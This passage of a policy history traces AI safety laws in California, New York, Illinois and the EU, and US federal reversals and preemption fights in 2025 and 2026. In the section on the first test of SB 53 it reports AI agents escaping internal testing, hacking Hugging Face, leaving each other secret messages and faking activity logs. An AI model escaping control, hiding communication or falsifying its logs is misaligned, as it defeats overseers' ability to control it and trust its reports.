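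The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Eight of the state's members of Congress also opposed it, and Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it was unusual for them to intervene in a state bill.

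Both sides commissioned polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians in July 2024 about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. Of those polled, 59 per cent were in favour and 20 per cent against. The Chamber of Commerce's question described a new state agency deciding how companies could develop AI, and small start-ups paying tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats. In that poll, 28 per cent were in favour and 46 per cent against. Neither question was neutral, but the Chamber's described the bill less accurately, because the bill's cost threshold would have exempted almost every small start-up.

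Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) criticized the decision. The public support was probably real but shallow, as in the national polls of 2023, so Newsom risked little by ignoring it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted evidence-based rules and gave the US AI Safety Institute's work as an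 example. Safety advocates had helped to staff the institute he cited in rejecting their bill.

Senator Scott Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", and complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. Newsom's objection about model size has held up fairly well, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But he later signed a law with the same computation threshold.

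### What SB 53 kept and dropped

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop its own safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Its principles include basing policy on empirical research and making AI systems more transparent (Regulatory Oversight, 2025).

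The experts called their approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. A disclosure law addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and publish what they do so that government can check it.

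Wiener had already introduced a small bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. On July 9 he rebuilt it around the experts' recommendations, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, announced. This is how the signed law compares with the vetoed bill:

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
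| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No restriction |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Oversight | A new board | An existing emergency office receives reports |
| Computing providers | Had to check customers | No duty |
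| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

Legislators weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the final amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, though they still had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they had caused harm.

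*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked that companies following federal or international frameworks count as complying with state law. It got a small part of this, since the state may accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports.

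The bargaining weakened the law's protections for employees. The specific protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may not be covered. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic supported the new bill. Its wording came from people with access, including the governor's experts, the sponsoring groups and the companies whose safety frameworks the bill copied. The public fight over SB 1047 probably still mattered, because Newsom convened the experts in response. Without that fight, California would have had less reason to commission a report or legislate on catastrophic risk.

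### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it required yearly audits, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

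Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, copies much of the text of California's law. It drops the audits, the deployment ban and the whistleblower section, and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

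New York's advocates kept some provisions that California's had lost. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules without going back to the legislature. That rulemaking power may matter most. The department has regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade, and it can charge the largest AI developers for the cost of supervising them.

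Illinois then restored the audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds as California |
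| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Same | Same, with the framework from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incidents that threaten life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
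| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Loss of control, a long-standing concern of AI safety researchers, is therefore now in the statutes of three states.

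Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, though the company may make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and give the redacted copy to the state.

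Auditors under the Illinois bill will check whether a company followed its framework, but they won't judge whether the framework was adequate. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, conceded in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry association, complained that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. Nobody has yet written a standard for an adequate framework, which is a problem for both Wisor and TechNet.

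SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, although they would have preferred a federal law. They already had to write frameworks for California, so a similar law in Illinois added little work for them. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and an OpenAI representative told them that aligned state laws could set a national direction.

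The Illinois audit resulted mostly from advocates' drafting. Public alarm helped win votes, but events caused more of that alarm than campaigns did. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model. In New York, public support was too weak to protect the version of the bill the legislature had passed.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

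The AI Act is older than the American laws and goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

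Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can evaluate a model itself and make a provider restrict or withdraw it, which none of the three American laws allows. Its fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. But as Wiener points out, companies send their safety plans to the EU privately, while California's SB 53 makes them publish theirs.

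The Act almost lost its rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, during the last negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with self-regulation, and European start-ups such as Mistral lobbied against binding duties. Parliament's negotiators refused, and the December compromise kept the duties but reserved the heaviest for the largest models. ChatGPT had made it hard to leave such models out, but advocates had been lobbying to include them since 2021. Drafting therefore influenced this law more than it did any of the American ones, and public campaigns had very little influence on it.

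The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants and finished in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the groups working on safety. Companies that sign must assess four risks from their most powerful models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

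After the European elections of June 2024, the Commission pushed to simplify EU law. For AI, this led to an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

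The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force and applied to a few companies, most of which had signed the Code. It postponed the high-risk rules, which would have applied to thousands of businesses before the technical standards were ready. This set back people worried about discrimination in hiring or lending by more than a year but had little effect on those worried about catastrophic risk.

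### The first test of SB 53

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

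The state concluded that this event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although it looks like the kind of event legislators wrote the law for. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The September 2025 amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so the bargaining probably helped create the gap. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

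Wiener, who has an obvious interest in saying so, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. His claim is plausible, since the vetoed bill counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured.

In August OpenAI, which had fought the law, asked California to strengthen it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to face stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development. The following month it backed four more Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. An embarrassing accident led the company to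 support these measures, after advocates and voters had failed to persuade it in two years of argument over SB 1047 and SB 53.

No fines are publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California legislators told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether companies were following the state's law. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Outsiders will find it hard to judge the results because incident reports are confidential. California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

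For now, insiders do much of the work of making SB 53 effective. People who had worked on the governor's expert report contributed to the Carnegie Endowment's guidance on implementing the law. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and others have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety. Few people know enough to do this work, but some of those who advised the state on how to check AI companies now work for those companies.

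The state laws have not yet been tested under new governors who oppose them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the federal government has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025. A new governor could not revoke SB 53 the way President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but could understaff the offices that carry it out, which would require no vote and attract little notice.

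## What the change of US government undid, 2025 to early 2026

Most of what insiders had won in Washington depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. Over the following months, his administration reviewed the rest of Biden's AI policy and kept more of it than many people expected.

### From the promise to the Action Plan

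Trump first promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. His complaint was about speech, and he also promised to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to replace the order with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (Fortune, 2024). Neither pledge mentioned the duty to report large training runs, the part of the order that mattered most to AI safety advocates.

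Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled dozens of Biden's measures and opened with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list, going by the lettering in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of the notes to the US Code. Even some of Trump's allies in the industry struggled to say what was wrong with it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called it too long but strongly agreed with parts of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*.

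Three days later, Trump issued a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". They had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the new order "a placeholder" and told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies.

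Prospects for safety advocates seemed to worsen in February 2025, when Elizabeth Kelly announced that she was leaving as director of the US AI Safety Institute. At the Paris summit on February 11, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*), but most coverage omitted that qualification.

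A week later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency, targeting staff in their probationary first year. The institute had about 30 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025), and most were recent hires. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, called the institute "effectively done for".

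That forecast was wrong. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and assigned the centre to test AI models for national security risks.

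The AI Action Plan followed on July 23. According to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the administration wanted CAISI to lead the evaluation of frontier models for risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan also recommended research on understanding AI systems and keeping them under human control, more federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and stronger enforcement of chip export controls. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI thought the recommendations on understanding AI systems were useful for safety, and Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI security think tank, looked forward to the incident response system. However, these were recommendations to agencies and put no new safety duty on the companies.

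In a partisan part of the plan, the administration also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. CSET pointed out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation.

### What ended and what stayed

| Measure | What it rested on | Fate by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
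| Reporting of large training runs and clusters | Biden's order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended |
| Reporting of foreign customers by cloud companies | A proposed rule under Biden's order | Frozen |
| The US institute | The Commerce Department's own authority | Renamed, still testing models |
| Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements | Rewritten, and three more companies joined |
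| National security memorandum on AI | A presidential memorandum | Sent for review, outcome unclear |
| Memoranda on agencies' use of AI | Biden's order and earlier laws | Rewritten |
| Shared computing for researchers | Biden's order, after a 2020 law | Continued |
| NIST's risk framework | The same 2020 law | Continued, with a revision planned |
| Chip export controls of 2022 and 2023 | Export control law | Continued, but looser |
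| Worldwide chip export rule of January 2025 | Export control law | Ended before it applied |

The reporting duty was the clearest loss. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer described it as a key part of the order still in effect on the day Trump took office. Much of the rest consisted of reports that agencies had already written. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the AP. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise concluded that the repeal had little substantive effect. That conclusion is fair for the one-off tasks but leaves out the reporting duty, which was valuable because companies had to report again with each new model.

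The Commerce Department's proposals for permanent reporting rules, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies, did not advance after Trump froze all pending regulations on his first day. David Robusto, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, expected the developers' rule to fail because some Republicans in Congress considered it a misuse of the Defense Production Act.

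The new administration kept some of Biden's safeguards on federal agencies' own use of AI. Biden's memoranda had set safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems, terms the new administration disliked. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the memoranda with versions that merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and still required agencies to test such systems before using them. Congress had required guidance of this kind in 2020, so the administration had to replace the memoranda if it withdrew them.

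The National Science Foundation's pilot programme, which gives academics computing power and data for AI research, continued after the order that founded it was revoked. The foundation later funded an operations centre meant to make the programme permanent. In *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, Kelley (2026) reported the centre's launch in September.

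It is less clear whether the change of government undid the national security memorandum of October 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the new administration to re-examine the memorandum and thought the administration might keep much of the text, which was written to promote American leadership in AI. The testing role that the memorandum gave the institute reappeared in the Action Plan.

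The change of government had mixed effects on chip export controls, the insiders' oldest success. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting sales of advanced chips to most of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The older controls aimed at China stayed, but Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the proceeds. Congress raised the budget of the office that enforces the controls by 25 per cent, to $235 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the money.

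### The institute under its new name

The institute survived by Lewis's standard for US agencies, but its function narrowed. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that omitted the danger of AI escaping human control, which Biden's order had named. He also gave it two competitive tasks: assessing Chinese and other foreign models, and guarding against "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

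The administration also tried to shrink NIST, the agency around it. It asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal 2026, and a House panel refused, according to MeriTalk. Congress eventually raised the budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, more than twice the request. In October 2025 the Commerce Department laid off staff at NIST, the export control office and other offices. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) reported that a budget office filing put the total at about 600 people, that a department official put it closer to 440, and that a judge temporarily blocked the firings.

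CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thought it needed close to $100 million. Even so, offices created by one administration and denounced by the next do not usually keep their funding.

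The centre also kept testing models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that found security weaknesses, and in May 2026 it published another on a newer DeepSeek model. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the centre published only a few of its results.

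The new agreements were announced a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of AI models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The three companies may have signed because they expected something stricter. But 40 evaluations take a small staff a long time, so much of that work must have been done while the administration was publicly scornful of AI safety.

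### Why some measures lasted

A measure's legal basis affected how quickly it could be ended more than whether it was. The reporting duty ended as soon as Trump revoked the order behind it. The institute did not depend on that order and stayed open, but Lutnick could have closed it with the same authority he used to rename it. The worldwide chip rule was a formal regulation and lasted four months, while the research computing programme outlived the order that created it. The institute's separate legal basis mostly helped by delaying the decision on its fate past January 20, and by June its supporters had made their case.

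Critics could also use a measure's weak legal basis as an argument against it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Washington Examiner (*GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*) that Biden should not have tried "to make AI laws by executive decree".

Usefulness to national security explains most of what CAISI still does. It has kept its tests for biological weapons and cyberattack risks and expanded its studies of Chinese models. But national security cannot be the whole explanation, because Commerce had also justified the reporting duty on defence grounds, and that duty was dropped first.

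**Industry support** fits more of the cases. In the previous Congress, more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had backed a law to make the institute permanent. In April 2026, a letter asking House appropriators to fund NIST and CAISI carried 26 signatures, including those of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software company Workday and a software trade association (U.S. House, 2026). The institute offered companies free, voluntary testing by experts, and the research programme offered academics computing power that companies helped to supply. The reporting duty lacked such support. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump backer, had attacked government scrutiny of this kind as "onerous regulations", and Nvidia had publicly opposed the worldwide chip rule. The main exception is the 2022 chip controls, which cost American companies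 sales but survived in part because hostility to China was strong in both parties.

**Party association** decided the fate of Biden's AI order as a whole, and of many of the names. Trump disliked that order but praised another, on building data centres, that Biden had signed a week before leaving office, calling it "something that I would like". He revoked that one too in July 2025, and signed his own order on data centres the same day. Measures that originated before Biden's presidency fared better. Congress had called for both the risk framework and the study behind the research computing programme in a 2020 law, during Trump's first term.

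The insider strategy had become a partisan grievance by then. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee complained in a letter that agencies had to rely on "temporary—but influential" AI fellows from outside organisations to complete the order's tasks. Placing staff had helped get the order written and carried out, but it also gave opponents a reason to distrust the result.

With about ten measures and four overlapping explanations, nobody can isolate one cause. The closest thing to a rule is that compulsory duties on American companies ended, except those aimed at China, while voluntary services stayed.

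### Were the gains hollow?

Some people thought in 2025 that insiders had very little left. A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that losing visibility into the most powerful models might not matter in the short term but would be dangerous later. Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School saw the renaming as a real shift away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" (Carvao (2025)). On this view, CAISI survived by becoming useful to people who did not share its founders' worries and who could redirect it at any time.

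Later events support part of this. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and asked it to let the work continue (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

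Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposite view, welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His group had lobbied for the institute and had reason to call the outcome a success, but the later record supports his view on testing. The centre had agreements with two companies when Biden left office and with five by May 2026. When the White House grew worried about AI that spring, the government already had people who knew how to test a frontier model, and companies were used to letting them do it.

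The second view is stronger on the government's ability to test models, and the first is stronger on its right to know about them. Insiders had won both by the end of 2024, but only the ability to test survived. Losing the right to know probably did little harm at first, because hardly any model had crossed the order's threshold by then. The loss mattered more as models improved, since a developer that preferred to keep the government out could decline to sign an agreement. From January 2026, the main legal duty on American developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks came from a California law that the same administration wanted to override.

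## The fight over overriding state laws, 2025 to 2026

After President Trump revoked the federal duty to report large training runs, any new binding rules for American AI companies were likely to come from the states. The industry's allies in Washington turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. It can also forbid state rules without writing any federal ones, which is what Republicans tried first.

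Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that companies sell the same model in every state and that small firms would struggle most to follow fifty sets of rules. By mid-2025 there were nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 more proposals, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Their argument was weaker for laws on catastrophic risk, because no state had passed one yet and the proposals covered only the largest developers.

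### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd rule its provisions must concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving grants from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

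The Senate parliamentarian accepted the new version, but it gave Republicans another reason to object. Axios (2025) reported that some worried about losing popular internet grants as well as state laws they valued. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the House bill but said in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium.

The moratorium collapsed in less than three days:

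- **Sunday, June 29.** Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including certain protections for children and artists. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement".
- **Monday, June 30.** Blackburn backed out, less than 24 hours after making the deal, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By the end of the day she was leading an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins.
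- **Tuesday, July 1.** At around 4:30 in the morning, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had opposed the moratorium. Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted with the majority. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep the moratorium.

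A few senators decided the outcome, despite the lopsided count. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republicans were enough to remove the moratorium if every Democrat voted to do so. Blackburn and Collins were two of them. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an interest in saying so, but the exemptions were meant to answer objections like hers, and few other doubters would have found them convincing once she rejected them. After that, senators had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose.

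### What changed Blackburn's mind

In a floor speech that morning, Blackburn listed privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that "our states" had acted instead. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* reported that she had worried the moratorium would block Tennessee's Elvis Act, which bans using AI to mimic musicians' voices without consent. She also said the moratorium could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and she did not mention catastrophic risk in any of these statements.

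Of the several groups that had been pressing the same points, state officials were the broadest. Inside Privacy counted legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The 40 attorneys general had to include members of both parties, and the governors made it safer for Republican senators to oppose something Trump wanted. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors". Blackburn also had a personal reason to listen to state officials, since she announced that August that she was running for governor of Tennessee.

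Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She argued that without federal rules the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", PBS reported.

Populist conservatives also opposed the moratorium. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis campaigned against it on Bannon's show and urged listeners to call senators. It is hard to tell how much the calls mattered, because they leave no text to match. But these listeners were part of Blackburn's base, and her line about protecting conservatives suggests she was thinking of them.

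AI safety groups lobbied too, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill. There is little public evidence of their influence. When the moratorium failed, Cruz blamed "outside interests". According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, his list of opponents included China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". The list left out the Republican governors and attorneys general, so it is a poor guide to who defeated the moratorium. Still, Cruz had attacked RAND and its AI safety funders in a letter the year before, and would probably have blamed them again if he had thought they were responsible.

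AI safety groups were probably useful but not decisive. The governors, attorneys general and parents would still have opposed the moratorium without them, and Blackburn would still have had every reason she gave. The safety groups had never come close to moving a majority of senators by themselves, so they would have had little chance without those allies. They could help by reading the drafts closely and explaining to Senate staff what the wording would do. Outsiders see little of that work, so this assessment may somewhat underestimate the groups' influence.

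AI safety advocates still gained a great deal from the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted three significant state bills on frontier AI that summer, in California, New York and Michigan. Newsom signed California's bill three months after the vote, and New York's governor signed a version of her state's bill in December. Under the moratorium, both states would have had to give up broadband money to keep these laws, though California might have done so.

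The win had broader support than the reporting duty insiders had gained under President Biden, which had depended on his signature and the support of a small group of experts. People in both parties defended state laws because they wanted to keep their own powers or protect children, and they would want this whoever was president. But the win only removed a provision from one bill, and the provision's supporters could try again.

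### The return in autumn and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House looked at attaching a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) found Republicans openly split. Greene wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate", and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser from the technology industry. Weigel cites an Edelman poll in which only 17 per cent of Americans wanted greater use of AI in everyday life. The leaders dropped the idea in early December.

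Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told agencies to attack state laws with the powers they already had:

1. The attorney general would set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
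2. The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make the states that had them ineligible for part of their broadband money.
3. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
4. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
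5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

Trump's aides would also draft a law for Congress. Trump told them to leave alone state laws on child safety, the subject that had hurt the moratorium most.

Trump criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. But he also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist mostly of disclosure requirements, so the second and fourth steps could threaten them more than one would expect from the fight over "ideological bias".

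### What the order has done in court

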